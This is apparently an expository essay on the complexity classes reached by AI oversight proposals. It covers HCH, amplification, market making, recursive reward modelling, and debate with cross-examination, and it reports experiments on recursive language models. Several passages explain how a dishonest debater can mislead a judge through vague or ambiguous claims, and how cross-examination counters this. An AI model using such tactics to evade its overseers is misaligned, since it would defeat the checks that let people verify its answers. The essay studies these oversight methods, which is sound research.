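Without memoisation, the exact number of calls depends on the questions. Yang and colleagues ask separately for the state, the head's position and the symbol in a cell, and their count grows at most in proportion to 4^T. Hubinger's rules need fewer calls, at most about 55 million at the bottom level for twenty steps. If H first found out which way the head moved and then asked about only the neighbour on that side, this would fall to 2²⁰, or about a million. All of these counts are still exponential in T. For a typical hard problem in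 EXP, T is itself exponential in n, so the counts are doubly exponential in n.

Memoisation needs a store outside the calls, because no single reasoner has room for all the answers. For a problem in EXP, that store may need exponentially many entries. The basic model in the 2026 paper has no such store. In amplification, the trained model M can serve as one. Once M answers every question about step i−1 correctly, H can answer a question about step i after a few exchanges with M, without unfolding the tree beneath. But M must then store, or be able to compute, the contents of an exponentially large grid.

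### Why the tree can't decide more than EXP

The same idea shows that EXP is the limit. Suppose H works in polynomial time, and one polynomial q(n) limits the length of every question anywhere in the tree. With an alphabet of k symbols, there are fewer than N = k^(q(n)+1) possible questions. This number is exponential in n, but it is finite, and an ordinary machine can go through all of them as follows:

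1. Write a table with a line for each possible question, and leave every answer blank.
2. For each blank line, run H on that question and take the answers to H's sub-questions from the table. If H asks something that is still blank, skip the line for now. If H reaches an answer, write it in.
3. Repeat the second step until a full pass adds nothing new.

Every pass except the last fills in at least one line, so there are at most N + 1 passes. Each pass runs H at most N times, and each run looks up polynomially many answers in a table of about N lines. The total running time is about N³ times a polynomial, which is still exponential in n.

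The first pass answers every question that H can answer alone, the second answers those that depend only on the first group, and so on. If the tree below the original question is finite, the table eventually contains its answer. So weak HCH can't decide any problem outside EXP. Together with Hubinger's theorem, this shows that weak HCH decides exactly the problems in EXP.

The proof requires every question in the tree to stay within the length limit q(n). If each reasoner could ask a question one symbol longer than the one it received, the questions could grow without limit, and there would be no finite table to fill in.

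The proof also depends on the recursion ending. Suppose H answers a certain question by asking M the same question. H returns "yes" if M answers "yes", "maybe" if M answers "no", and "no" if M answers anything else. Only "yes" is consistent, so an optimal M must answer "yes". But the recursion never ends, so the table stays blank at that line. The upper bound therefore applies to HCH as a tree of calls that finishes. It doesn't by itself limit what H could get from an optimal M through self-referential questions.

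### Machines with a stack and machines that branch

Complexity theorists had proved results very close to these decades earlier. Cook (1971), in *Characterizations of pushdown machines in terms of time-bounded computers*, studied machines that have a work tape of limited length and a stack, which is unlimited memory that the machine can add to or remove from only at the top. He showed that with a work tape of length S, where S is at least log n, such a machine decides exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can decide in time exponential in S. The machine can run a tree of calls by keeping the current call on the work tape and the notes of the waiting callers on the stack. With work tapes of polynomial length, these machines decide exactly the problems in EXP.

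A chain also has waiting callers, but an ordinary machine can recreate their notes in polynomial space, because a single count is enough to find any caller. In a tree, the machine also needs a record of which of the three questions to follow at each level. When the tree has exponentially many levels, this record is exponentially long and does not fit in polynomial space.

The same contrast appears with much smaller memories. In *Subclasses of Ptime interpreted by programming languages*, Bhaskar, Kop and Simonsen consider Neil Jones's small language, whose programs can take data apart but can't build new data. These programs decide exactly the problems in P if they can use full recursion, and exactly those solvable in logarithmic space if they are limited to tail recursion.

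A related theorem of Cook's, about two-way pushdown automata, shows how much time memoisation can save. These simple machines have a stack and can read their input in both directions. Such a machine may run for exponential time, but an ordinary computer can find its answer in linear time. *Simulation of Two-Way Pushdown Automata Revisited* (2013) identifies memoisation as the key to this kind of speed-up, and describes how the computer scientist Donald Knuth used Cook's theorem to find a fast algorithm for locating a pattern in a text.

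The closest precursor to the HCH result is in *Alternation* (Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, 1981), which describes machines that can branch. At a branching point, a process starts several offspring, waits for each to accept or reject, and combines their answers with "and" or "or". The offspring work independently and communicate only with their own parent and offspring, much as the copies in HCH do. Chandra and colleagues proved that with space S, again at least log n, these machines decide exactly the problems that an ordinary machine can decide in time exponential in S.

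Their proof that branching machines can do this much uses the grid of cells against time. An offspring can only accept or reject, so a parent can't ask what is in a cell. Instead, it guesses what was in the boxes above, checks that they would produce the box in question, and starts an offspring to confirm each guess. To find the verdict, the machine guesses a time and a place at which the accepting state appears. (The proof uses four boxes because the state has a position of its own in the row, just before the symbol under the head. If the head moves left into a cell, the scanned symbol that caused the move is two places to the right.)

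Their proof of the upper limit fills in a table. An ordinary machine lists every configuration that fits in the available space, marks them all as unsettled, and goes through the list repeatedly until no verdicts change. Configurations that never lead to a verdict stay unsettled, like the blank lines in the table for HCH. So the EXP result for weak HCH is close to a restatement of a classical theorem, with a person doing the small amount of work at each branching point.

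### The sequence is as long as before

Asking for single cells shrinks the contexts but doesn't shorten the sequence. A question about step T needs an answer about step T−1, which needs an answer about step T−2, so the calls nest T + 1 deep. Each call can ask its three questions at the same time, which keeps the critical path proportional to T rather than to 3^T, but the recursion must still go through every step, however much storage or extra help is available.

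If the workers store their answers, they can start from the input and fill in the grid row by row, so nobody has to wait in the middle of a call. Extra workers can divide up the boxes in a row, but they need that row's answers before they can fill in the next. At one second per row, a million steps take as long as a chain of a million one-second calls. The 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps in the example above would never finish, even though each question about them fits on a few pages.

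## How depth, message length and pointers set the limit

With messages of polynomial length, a chain of calls decides the problems in PSPACE, and a branching tree of unlimited depth decides those in EXP. The tree needs both branching and unlimited depth to do this. If it has only polynomially many levels, it can decide no more than a chain can, and if it makes only polynomially many calls, it can decide no more than a single reasoner can. However, a chain can decide more than any of these trees if its messages may contain pointers to text of any length.

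The table gives the class for each arrangement and the training proposals that reach it. Two of the proposals appear here for the first time. In recursive reward modelling, trained assistants help a person judge how well the next agent behaves. In market making, one model predicts what a person will eventually believe, while another offers arguments that might change the person's mind.

| Arrangement | Class | Proposals that reach it |
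|---|---|---|
| Polynomially many calls in all | P | Imitating a human who works alone |
| Polynomial depth, with branching | PSPACE | Debate |
| Unlimited depth, no branching | PSPACE | Imitative amplification, in Hubinger's first proof |
| Unlimited depth, with branching | EXP | Imitative amplification with weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
| Unlimited depth, with pointers to text of any length | R, all decidable problems | Imitative amplification with strong HCH, market making with pointers |

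The result for P is the easiest to justify. One call can decide any problem in P. If there are polynomially many calls, an ordinary machine can run them one after another in polynomial time. For example, n² calls of n³ steps each take n⁵ steps in total.

Without pointers, every message must also stay within a single polynomial length limit. Limiting each call to polynomial time in the length of its own question doesn't guarantee this. If each reasoner could write a message whose length was the square of the length of the one it received, a 10-symbol question could lead to messages of 100, 10,000 and 100 million symbols, and the fifth message could have 10³² symbols.

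### Halving the run

Polynomial depth can be enough for a long computation. The chain and the recursion on single cells both need a level for every step, but in 1970 the computer scientist Walter Savitch published a recursion that needs far fewer. In his recursion, a reasoner asks whether the machine can get from configuration A to configuration B in at most 2ᵏ steps. The answer is yes exactly when the machine can get from A to some midpoint configuration M, and from M to B, in at most 2ᵏ⁻¹ steps each. Each level halves the number of steps, so ten levels reduce 1,024 steps to a single step, which a reasoner can check against the machine's table.

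In a debate, one of the debaters names the midpoint. A tree has nobody to name it, so it has to try every possibility. Suppose ten bits are enough to write down a whole configuration, including the state and the head position. Then there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible midpoints. One reasoner could perhaps go through 1,024 of them, but with a hundred bits there would be more than 10³⁰. So the reasoners choose the midpoint one bit at a time:

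1. The reasoner asks two copies of itself whether there is a suitable midpoint that starts with 0, and whether there is one that starts with 1. It answers "yes" if either copy does.
2. Each copy does the same for the next bit. After ten levels, the midpoint is complete.
3. The reasoner with the complete midpoint asks two copies about the two halves of the run. It answers "yes" only if both copies do.

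Each halving therefore takes eleven levels, and ten halvings take 110. Every reasoner above the bottom asks two questions, so the bottom level may have as many as 2¹¹⁰ calls, or about 1.3 × 10³³. The chain does the same job with about 1,024 calls.

The first reasoner also needs to know which B to ask about. As with the single cells, a small change to the machine solves this. The machine erases its tape and returns its head to a fixed cell before accepting, so it has only one accepting configuration.

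If a machine halts and its configurations fit in s bits, it runs for fewer than 2ˢ steps. The tree halves the run at most s times, and each halving takes s + 1 levels, so it needs at most s(s + 1) levels. When s is 100, the run could take more than 10³⁰ steps, but the tree would need at most 10,100 levels. A tree of polynomial depth can therefore decide every problem in PSPACE.

It can't decide anything more, because an ordinary machine can work through such a tree in polynomial space. The machine follows one path at a time and stores only the notes of the callers on that path. In the example, each caller's notes consist of A, B, the part of the midpoint chosen so far, two small counters and perhaps one answer. That is about forty bits per caller, or about 4,400 bits for 110 levels. At a billion calls per second, however, 10³³ calls would still take about 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

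Savitch had a different purpose, which was to show that if a machine allowed to guess can decide a problem with space S, an ordinary machine can decide it with space proportional to S². The ordinary machine tries the midpoints one after another inside each call, so it needs only one level per halving. As Yang and colleagues point out, the total space is the number of levels times the workspace at each level.

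Memoisation helps less here than it did with single cells. Each question specifies two configurations, part of a third, and the number of halvings left. With ten bits there are about 21 billion such questions, far fewer than 10³³ but still about 20 million times the length of the run. The stored answers would also need space that grows exponentially with s, while the appeal of Savitch's recursion is that it needs so little space.

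### What depth adds for language models

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, the 2026 paper by Yang and colleagues, applies these ideas to a language model that can call itself. Software keeps a stack of texts, and the model sees only the top one. The model writes until it produces either a call or a return. After a call, the software puts the sub-question on top of the stack as a new text. After a return, the software deletes the top text and adds only the answer to the end of the caller's text, and the model continues from there.

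In the basic version, the caller gets back an answer but doesn't keep the question it asked. One variant keeps the question in the caller's text, and another shows the original problem to every call.

The theorems limit only local space, the length of the longest single text, and ignore the cost of storing the waiting texts and moving them back. Yang and colleagues work out what a model can decide with a local space proportional to S, where S is at least the length of the input:

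| Recursion | Limit in terms of S | Class if S is polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| None | Every problem solvable in S steps, and none that needs much more than S² | P |
| A fixed number of levels | The problems solvable in space S | PSPACE |
| Unlimited depth | The problems solvable in time exponential in S | EXP |

Without recursion, every reasoning step stays in the context, so context length limits the number of steps. With a fixed number of levels (two are enough), the model can work as a chain does. With unlimited depth, it can ask for the contents of one cell at a given step. For a run of a million steps, the context must then hold the input and about forty bits to identify the step and the cell, while a model without recursion would need room for about a million tokens.

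The paper's abstract calls recursion strictly more powerful than any single-context method. That is probably true, but proving it would require showing that some problems solvable in exponential time can't be solved in the corresponding amount of space, which nobody has done. Later in the paper, Yang and colleagues describe the gap between PSPACE and EXP as "widely believed to be strict". Recursion's advantage over a model with no recursion and no context management is certain, because P and EXP are known to differ.

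These limits also apply to much more general programs, which Yang and colleagues call scaffolds. A scaffold can query several language models and tools, rewrite its own text by any fixed rule, and start new runs of itself or of other scaffolds. For example, one scaffold might propose proofs while another checks them and sends any unproved subgoals back to the first. If each run holds at most L symbols at a time, the whole system can decide only problems solvable in time exponential in L. If the runs also nest only to a fixed depth, it can decide only problems solvable in space proportional to L.

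A method that manages a single context is a scaffold that never starts another run, so the space limit applies to it. Therefore, no such method can decide a larger class of problems than summarising can, though some may be more convenient or reliable.

The theorem assumes that each tool works within the same limits on time and space, since otherwise a tool could solve the hard problem by itself. It also assumes that a tool is a fixed function that always gives the same answer to the same question. A notebook isn't a fixed function, because what a reader finds there depends on what somebody wrote earlier. Turing's worker can get by with almost no memory of his own because he keeps the calculation on a tape of any length. So the limit doesn't cover an agent that keeps its work in files it can read and rewrite.

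Yang and colleagues warn that recursion doesn't help a model read a long input. If the answer is in a document longer than the context, the model first needs another way to find the right passage. They also note that the simulation may need exponential depth and that repeated calls can increase the total work without memoisation.

### Satisfiability puzzles and small Go boards

Yang and colleagues tested recursion on two kinds of search. The first is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of making a list of conditions true together. In one puzzle, five scientists each decide whether to join a project, subject to conditions such as "either Alice joins or Carol does not". The model tries "Alice joins" and calls itself on what remains. If the answer is "no", it tries "Alice does not join". Each call settles at least one more person's decision, so the search needs only polynomial depth, never greater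 than the number of people.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion parameters, on worked examples of this search. The examples used easy and medium puzzles with at most 15 variables. They tested the model on 100 new puzzles at each of three difficulty levels. The other results in the table are for general-purpose models given the puzzles as ordinary prompts.

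| Correct answers (%) | Easy, 4–19 conditions | Medium, 20–30 | Hard, 31–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive model, 3 billion parameters | 98 | 95 | 64 |
| Qwen3-235B | 88.0 | 64.8 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-14B | 84.3 | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 | 55.2 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA3.3-70B | 65.1 | 58.1 | 52.9 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Only the recursive model had special training on these puzzles, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from recursion. A fairer comparison would train the same small model on the same searches written out in a single text, but the SAT experiment didn't include one. With only 100 hard puzzles, a score of 64% is compatible with a true success rate from about 54% to 73%. The model probably does better than guessing, but it still fails on many searches that are longer than those it trained on.

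The Go experiment has a better comparison. The task is to decide whether the player to move can force a win on a 4×4 board. An exact solver found the answers and recorded the search behind each one. Proving a win requires finding one move that leaves the opponent in a losing position, while proving a loss requires checking every legal move. The researchers left out positions whose searches ran into draws.

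Three copies of a small network with about 3.2 million parameters were trained on the same searches in different formats. One copy kept the whole search in a single text. Another used PENCIL, which deletes intermediate steps once they are finished and keeps the results. The third put each position in a separate call.

| Measure | Single text | PENCIL | Recursive calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step of the search correct | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
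| Every step correct, on longer searches than in training | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Correct verdict | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Correct verdict with a valid search behind it | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Longest context, in tokens | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

There are only two possible verdicts on a small board, so a network can often get the right one from a faulty search. The three methods give the right verdict about equally often, but this doesn't show that they work equally well. The network with the single text gave the right verdict in 96.9% of its runs, but only 81.6% had both the right verdict and a valid search.

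For the longer searches, the researchers separated the training and test positions by the length of the single text, which averaged 677 tokens in training and 6,956 in the test. They measured whether the network could predict every token of the solver's search when given the correct text up to that point. Recursion clearly helped, but the network still made at least one error in more than 60% of the searches. The researchers didn't report verdicts for these searches.

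Recursion made the contexts much shorter without reducing the total amount of text. The longer searches averaged 9,876 tokens in the recursive format, about 40% more than in the single text, but these were spread over about 316 calls that averaged about 31 tokens each.

The Go experiment gives evidence that a small network learns a long search more easily when it sees only the part it is working on. It doesn't test the theorems about complexity classes. Those theorems are about problems that can grow without limit, while a 4×4 board has a fixed number of positions, and all three networks had enough context for the searches.

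### Pointers to text of any length

In the arrangements so far, a message has to contain the information the next reasoner needs. Strong HCH also lets a message point to that information instead. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger proves that this is enough to reach R, using the chain of whole configurations with one change to how it represents the tape.

The tape on each side of the head becomes a linked list. Each record contains one symbol and a pointer to the next record further from the head. Besides the original problem, a message then needs only the state, the symbol under the head, and a pointer to the start of each list.

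Take the machine that adds one to 0111. At the start, the head is over the last 1 in the state "carry". The left pointer leads to a record with a 1, then another with a 1, then one with a 0. The right pointer leads to nothing. H carries out a step as follows:

1. H looks up the state and the symbol in the machine's table, which gives "write 0, move left, stay in carry".
2. H makes a new record with the 0 that the machine has just written. This becomes the start of the right-hand list.
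3. H follows the left pointer, reads the 1 it finds there, and makes that the symbol under the head.
4. H moves the left pointer to the next record and sends the new message.

These steps take the same time whether the tape has four cells or a billion. Hubinger uses lists with links in both directions, but links away from the head are enough. H also has to copy the original problem, which takes time proportional to its length n. So H works in polynomial time however much memory the machine uses. The machine only has to halt, and every problem in R has a machine that always halts. Conversely, an ordinary machine with an unlimited tape can carry out any tree of calls that finishes, so even with pointers such a tree can't solve problems outside R.

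This construction never branches, so it is a chain. With pointers, a chain can decide every problem in R, rather than only those in PSPACE, because the messages no longer have to hold the machine's memory.

A pointer also takes up space, because it has to distinguish one record from all the others. A billion records need pointers of about 30 bits. Pointers of polynomial length can distinguish exponentially many records, which is enough memory to decide any problem in NEXP if H reuses the pointers of discarded records. But some problems in R need far more memory. A machine that uses 2^(2ⁿ) cells needs pointers of about 2ⁿ bits. For n = 100 that is more than 10³⁰ bits, which H couldn't read or copy in polynomial time. The proof avoids this problem by letting H pass on and follow a pointer in one step, whatever its length.

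Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the debate paper, has made the same objection to a version of debate with pointers. He finds the idea simple but "very silly" as a model of real computers, because no computer has unlimited internal state. The proof also assumes that nobody changes the stored text between the call that writes it and the call that reads it.

None of this is a reason to avoid pointers in practice. An agent uses a pointer when it gives a helper the name of a file instead of its contents. But real file systems are finite, and the result about R applies only to unlimited storage.

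### Approval, reward models and markets

Hubinger's other results apply the same constructions to different ways of training the model. In approval-based amplification, H can score M's answers in polynomial time only if the answers are short. The recursion on single cells produces short answers, so approval-based amplification reaches EXP, as *Weak HCH accesses EXP* shows.

In recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and colleagues, a reward model learns to predict how a human would judge an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns to maximise the reward model's score. Trained agents then help the human judge other agents. Leike and colleagues had shown that this reaches NP. Hubinger raised this to EXP by considering an agent whose only action is to answer a question, with the human scoring the answer as in approval-based amplification.

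Market making is Hubinger's own proposal, described in *AI safety via market making*. A model M predicts what a human H will eventually think about a question, and a second model, Adv, looks for the argument that will move H furthest from that prediction. M then predicts again given the argument, and the process repeats until the predictions stop changing. The name comes from an analogy with a betting market, in which M sets the price and Adv is a trader who can profit whenever the price is wrong. Only M is used after training.

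To reach EXP, H considers only arguments of a certain form. For example, Adv may argue that a cell contains 0 after step i because M predicts certain symbols and a certain state after step i−1, and the machine's table then gives 0. H checks this one step and ignores the argument if it fails. If M is right about step i−1, only the correct argument about step i passes the check. So a wrong prediction about step i can't be stable, because Adv could change H's mind with the correct argument. By induction, stable predictions are correct at every step. With pointers, similar reasoning about whole configurations reaches R.

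A commenter on the proposal disagreed, placing market making at NP, below debate. On this view, market making works only if Adv can find an argument of polynomial length that H can verify alone. The commenter's example is adding up N numbers when each argument may mention only two numbers and their sum. Debate needs a transcript length proportional to log N, while market making needs one proportional to N.

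The disagreement is about whether arguments can rely on M's predictions about other questions. Hubinger later changed the procedure to allow queries to M about any question, not just the one under discussion, and the EXP proof depends on this. If the question is the sum of eight numbers, Adv can then argue that the total is 37 because M predicts 20 for the first four and 17 for the last four. H only has to check one addition, and M's predictions for the two halves must withstand arguments of the same kind.

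## What debate and cross-examination can decide

Debate and trees of polynomial depth can both decide any problem in PSPACE, but in a debate the debaters do the searching and the judge reads very little. For a run of 1,024 steps, a tree that uses Savitch's recursion can take 10³³ calls, because its reasoners have to try every midpoint. In a debate about the same run, one debater names ten midpoints and the judge never sees the other branches.

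### One path for a whole tree

Suppose Alice and Bob play a game of 20 moves with ten choices at each move. Whether Alice can force a win depends on all 10²⁰ possible games. A position is winning for her if it is her turn and at least one of her moves leads to another winning position, or if it is Bob's turn and all of his moves do.

If Alice and Bob both play perfectly, whichever player starts in a winning position keeps it until the end, because that player always has a move that preserves the win and the opponent has no move that overturns it. The result of one game therefore gives the value of the whole tree. The judge only has to know the rules and how to score the final position.

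In an ordinary-language example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where to go on holiday. Alice answers "Alaska" and Bob answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. They don't go through every argument about beaches and weather. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because that would concede that Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

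With weaker players, one game is only evidence about the tree. Alice may win from a losing position because Bob missed the right reply.

### From a fixed number of turns to PSPACE

To turn this into a theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm H and give the debaters unlimited computing power. The class of problems debate can solve then depends on how many statements the debaters make before H decides.

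| Statements | When the answer is "yes" | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts the question | P | Does this road map connect town A to town B? |
| One | Some x makes H accept | NP | Do some of these numbers add up to the target? |
| Two | Some x makes H accept whatever y is | Σ₂P | Is there a smaller circuit that does the same job as this one? |
| A fixed number n | "Some" and "whatever" alternate n times | ΣₙP | |
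| Polynomially many | They alternate polynomially many times | PSPACE | Can the first player force a win at Go with a turn limit? |

For the circuit question, Alice shows a smaller circuit and Bob looks for an input on which it differs from the original. The judge runs both circuits on that input. Without Bob, the judge would have to try all 2¹⁰⁰ cases to check a circuit with 100 input bits.

The classes of problems that debates with a fixed number of statements can decide make up the polynomial hierarchy. Complexity theorists believe that each extra statement lets debates decide more problems, but they haven't proved it.

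Turn-taking matters because a later choice can depend on an earlier one. For example, suppose Alice wins if "x or y is 1, and y differs from z" is true, and Bob wins otherwise, where each letter is 0 or 1. Alice chooses x, then Bob chooses y, then Alice chooses z. Alice can always win by choosing x = 1 and then making z the opposite of Bob's y. If she had to choose z before Bob chose y, he could copy her z and win. There are eight ways to fill in the letters, but the judge checks only the one the players reach.

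A quantified Boolean formula consists of a condition like this and the order of the choices. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE relies on a textbook theorem that every PSPACE problem can be written in this form, with polynomially many choices and a condition that H can check in polynomial time. The debaters play the game the formula describes, and Alice can force a win exactly when the answer is "yes".

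Debates of polynomial length can't decide any problem outside PSPACE, because an ordinary machine can work through all the possible debates one path at a time. Trees of polynomial depth have the same limit for the same reason.

### Halving a disputed run

The same theorem covers long serial computations. "The machine gets from A to B in 1,024 steps" means that there is a midpoint such that, whichever half Bob picks, that half also has a midpoint, and so on. Debaters can argue directly about a claim in this form.

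A computation starts with 4 and runs for eight steps. Each step squares the number, adds 1, and keeps the last two digits. The correct sequence is 4, 17, 90, 1, 2, 5, 26, 77, 30. Suppose Alice falsely claims that the last number is 50.

| Round | Stretch in dispute | Alice's midpoint | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From 4 at the start to 50 after step 8 | 2 after step 4 | The second half |
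| 2 | From 2 after step 4 to 50 after step 8 | 16 after step 6 | The first half |
| 3 | From 2 after step 4 to 16 after step 6 | 5 after step 5 | The second half |

The dispute is now about a single step, from 5 to 16. The judge works out 5² + 1 = 26, and Alice loses.

In the second round, Bob has to dispute the half that starts from a correct number and ends at a wrong one. The number after step 6 should be 26, so Alice's 16 is wrong, but 16 does lead to 57 and then to 50. If Bob disputed the half that starts from 16, Alice could defend every step of it.

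If Alice's claim about a stretch is false, Bob can always find a half for which her claim is also false, because if both halves were correct, the whole stretch would be correct too. If Alice is honest, both halves are correct in every round, so Bob has no false claim to challenge.

Debating a run of T steps takes about log₂ T rounds, so even 10³⁰ steps take only about 100 rounds. If each configuration has 100 bits, Alice's midpoints total about 10,000 bits, which is less than a page. But the debaters have to know what the machine is doing at every step they might argue about.

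Irving and colleagues use the same idea to count the prime numbers below 2ⁿ. Alice gives the total and the count for the lower half, Bob says which half she has miscounted, and they repeat this on that half until one number is left. The judge does some adding and subtracting, then tests whether that number is prime.

The protocol for simulations works only if the process is deterministic. If a step depends on a coin toss that nobody recorded, Alice can choose whichever result suits her, and the judge can't prove her wrong by checking the step.

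### What older work on debates adds

Complexity theorists studied these games long before anyone proposed them for AI. Demirci and Say (2012), in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, point out that a branching machine of the kind Chandra and colleagues described is the same thing as a judge reading a debate. One debater chooses at the machine's "or" branches, and the other chooses at its "and" branches.

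This explains why debate and weak HCH decide different complexity classes. When the judge has polynomial memory, limiting debate to polynomially many turns lowers the class it can decide from EXP to PSPACE, just as a polynomial limit on depth does for a tree.

Demirci and Say also describe debates in which one side can hide messages from the other. If the number of turns is unlimited, hiding messages lets a judge with memory s settle problems that take time doubly exponential in s, but with polynomially many turns it adds nothing, and the class of problems the judge can settle is still PSPACE. A debater who can't see some of the opponent's messages still remembers her own answers and can make later ones fit them, whereas cross-examination takes away that memory as well.

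### When the state is too long to write down

Halving requires Alice to state each midpoint in full. If the ring has a billion squares, she can only describe each midpoint, and a vague description may fit several states.

The eight-step run shows how she could exploit this. Suppose she may give only the last digit of each midpoint, and she says the number after step 6 ends in 6. If Bob disputes the first half, she says she meant 26, which correctly follows from the start. If he disputes the second half, she says she meant 16, which correctly leads to 50. Bob can't find a mistake in either half, even though the two halves use different numbers for step 6.

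A debater can exploit an ambiguous word by choosing its meaning after seeing which part of the argument the opponent attacks. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues encountered this problem in debates between people at OpenAI, which they describe in *Writeup* (2020). The debates used physics questions and limited statements to 250 characters. They illustrate the problem with a false claim that there are five primes up to 10. The dishonest debater says there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, the second count is correct, but the debater has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the second count is wrong because only 7 is left.

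In the Turing-machine version, the run has exponentially many steps and each state is longer than the whole transcript. After a couple of rounds, the start, midpoint and end states in a claim may all be described only vaguely. Exponentially many midpoints may fit the description of the start, and exponentially many others that of the end, even if none fits both. Bob can't find the faulty half with polynomially many ordinary questions.

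### Asking copies that can't compare answers

Barnes and colleagues let a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent wrote the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know what has happened since then or what other copies have answered. The debater can ask the same question several times and show the judge any of the answers.

In the run above, Bob asks a copy of Alice for the tens digit after step 6. If the copy answers 1, Alice means 16, and Bob disputes the first half. If it answers 2, Alice means 26, and he disputes the second half. If Alice later gives a different digit, Bob shows the judge the copy's answer. He can do this because the copy answered before knowing which half he would choose.

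Answering at random doesn't help Alice either. If each copy chooses between two digits by tossing a coin, the chance that ten copies all agree is 1 in 512. If they don't all agree, Bob can show the judge two that disagree.

For a very long run, the answers that Alice's copies would usually give to every question Bob could ask about a cell at a given step form an enormous table. Nobody writes this table out, but Alice has in effect committed to all of it at the start of the debate. Bob can repeatedly halve the run as if he could read the table, until the argument is about one step, which involves only a few symbols. If Alice gives the symbols in the table, the judge can see that the step is wrong, and if she gives different ones, Bob quotes copies that contradict her.

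The table also makes a much shorter debate possible. Alice's copies can commit her to the whole grid of cells against time, and Bob can go straight to a box that doesn't follow from the three above it, so the judge reads only those four boxes.

This already covers every problem in EXP. Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination takes debate further, from PSPACE to NEXP.

### Succinct-SAT

The standard example of a hard problem in NEXP is Succinct-SAT. Its input is a small circuit that describes a list of conditions too long to write down. Given the number of a condition, the circuit returns that condition, such as "variable 17 is true, or variable 4 is false, or variable 9 is true". The problem is to decide whether all the conditions can be true together. With 2¹⁰⁰ variables, even a list of variable values proving that the answer is yes would be too long to write down.

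Suppose Alice says "yes". The debate can go like this:

1. Bob gives the number of a condition that he thinks fails.
2. The judge runs the circuit to find out what the condition is.
3. Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for the value of each variable in it. The copies date from before he chose the condition.
4. If the values make the condition false, or Bob can show two copies giving different values for one variable, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

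If the answer is "yes", Alice can choose values that satisfy every condition and always answer from them, so Bob finds no false condition. If the answer is "no", any values she commits to make at least one condition false, and Bob can name that condition.

The copies have to be separate. Consider four conditions on two variables, where at least one part of each condition must hold:

| Condition | Fails only if |
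|---|---|
| x is true, or y is true | x and y are both false |
| x is false, or y is true | x is true and y is false |
| x is true, or y is false | x is false and y is true |
| x is false, or y is false | x and y are both true |

No values of x and y satisfy all four conditions, but Alice could satisfy any one of them if she heard it before giving the values. A copy that hears only "What is x?" doesn't know which condition Bob has in mind, so it can't choose its answer to fit.

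Barnes and colleagues worry that this game may have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing theirs alone. Alice's copies have to agree with each other while staying unpredictable to Bob, who may himself be a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where team-mates must choose the same move but have no private way to agree on it. If both team-mates always play rock, the other team wins by playing paper. If the team-mates choose at random, they often pick different moves and lose.

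In training, a dishonest Alice could keep switching to new values as Bob learns to predict her old ones. The argument for NEXP assumes that Bob can already predict her values.

### Black-box judges

A judge doesn't need two opponents to settle a problem in PSPACE if the judge can toss coins and rewrite the whole question as algebra. A famous theorem, IP = PSPACE, says that a polynomial-time judge can do it by questioning one prover, even a dishonest one. (IP stands for "interactive proof".)

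A small counting problem shows the main idea. How many ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1 make "x or y" true? There are three. Now replace "x or y" with the formula 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which simplifies to x + y − xy. It gives 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false, but it also has a value for other numbers. The judge can use those other numbers to catch a lie:

1. The prover falsely claims that the total is 4. The judge asks for a formula that adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and leaves x open. The correct formula is x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3, so the prover has to send something else, such as 2x + 1.
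2. The judge picks a random number for x, say 5. The false formula gives 11, while the true one gives 6. (They agree only at x = 0.) The prover now has to defend 11 as the total for x = 5.
3. The judge asks for a formula with y left open, and the prover sends 5 + y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. The judge picks y = 7, which gives 12.
4. The judge puts x = 5 and y = 7 into the original formula and gets −23, so the prover has lied.

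The real proof adds some steps to keep the formulas simple, and does its arithmetic modulo a large prime to keep the numbers small. If the prime is large enough, a liar is very unlikely to escape detection by luck.

The method fails when the question depends on human judgement. Suppose the condition is "the supervisor would approve a plan with options x and y" instead of "x or y". A value of 1 means the plan includes that option, and 0 means it doesn't. The supervisor can judge the plan (1, 0), but (5, 7) doesn't describe a plan, so the judge can't do the last check. With two options, the judge could build a formula from the supervisor's four answers, but a hundred options would require 2¹⁰⁰ answers.

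Theorists study this by modelling the supervisor as an oracle, as in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. A result relativises if it stays true when every party has access to the same oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because with a random oracle, a verifier questioning one prover can decide less than PSPACE with the same oracle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) therefore use competing provers in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

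The debate theorem does relativise. The debaters choose actual values for every letter, and the judge evaluates the condition only on those values. If the condition includes a call to the supervisor, the judge makes the call and the proof still holds.

Larger classes show the same contrast between proofs that rewrite the judge's reasoning as algebra and proofs that only consult it:

| Class | If the judge can rewrite the question as algebra | If the question involves a black box |
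|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two competing debaters |
| NEXP | Two provers who can't communicate with each other | Two competing debaters, with cross-examination |
| RE | Two provers who can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles | Two competing debaters, with pointers to text of any length |

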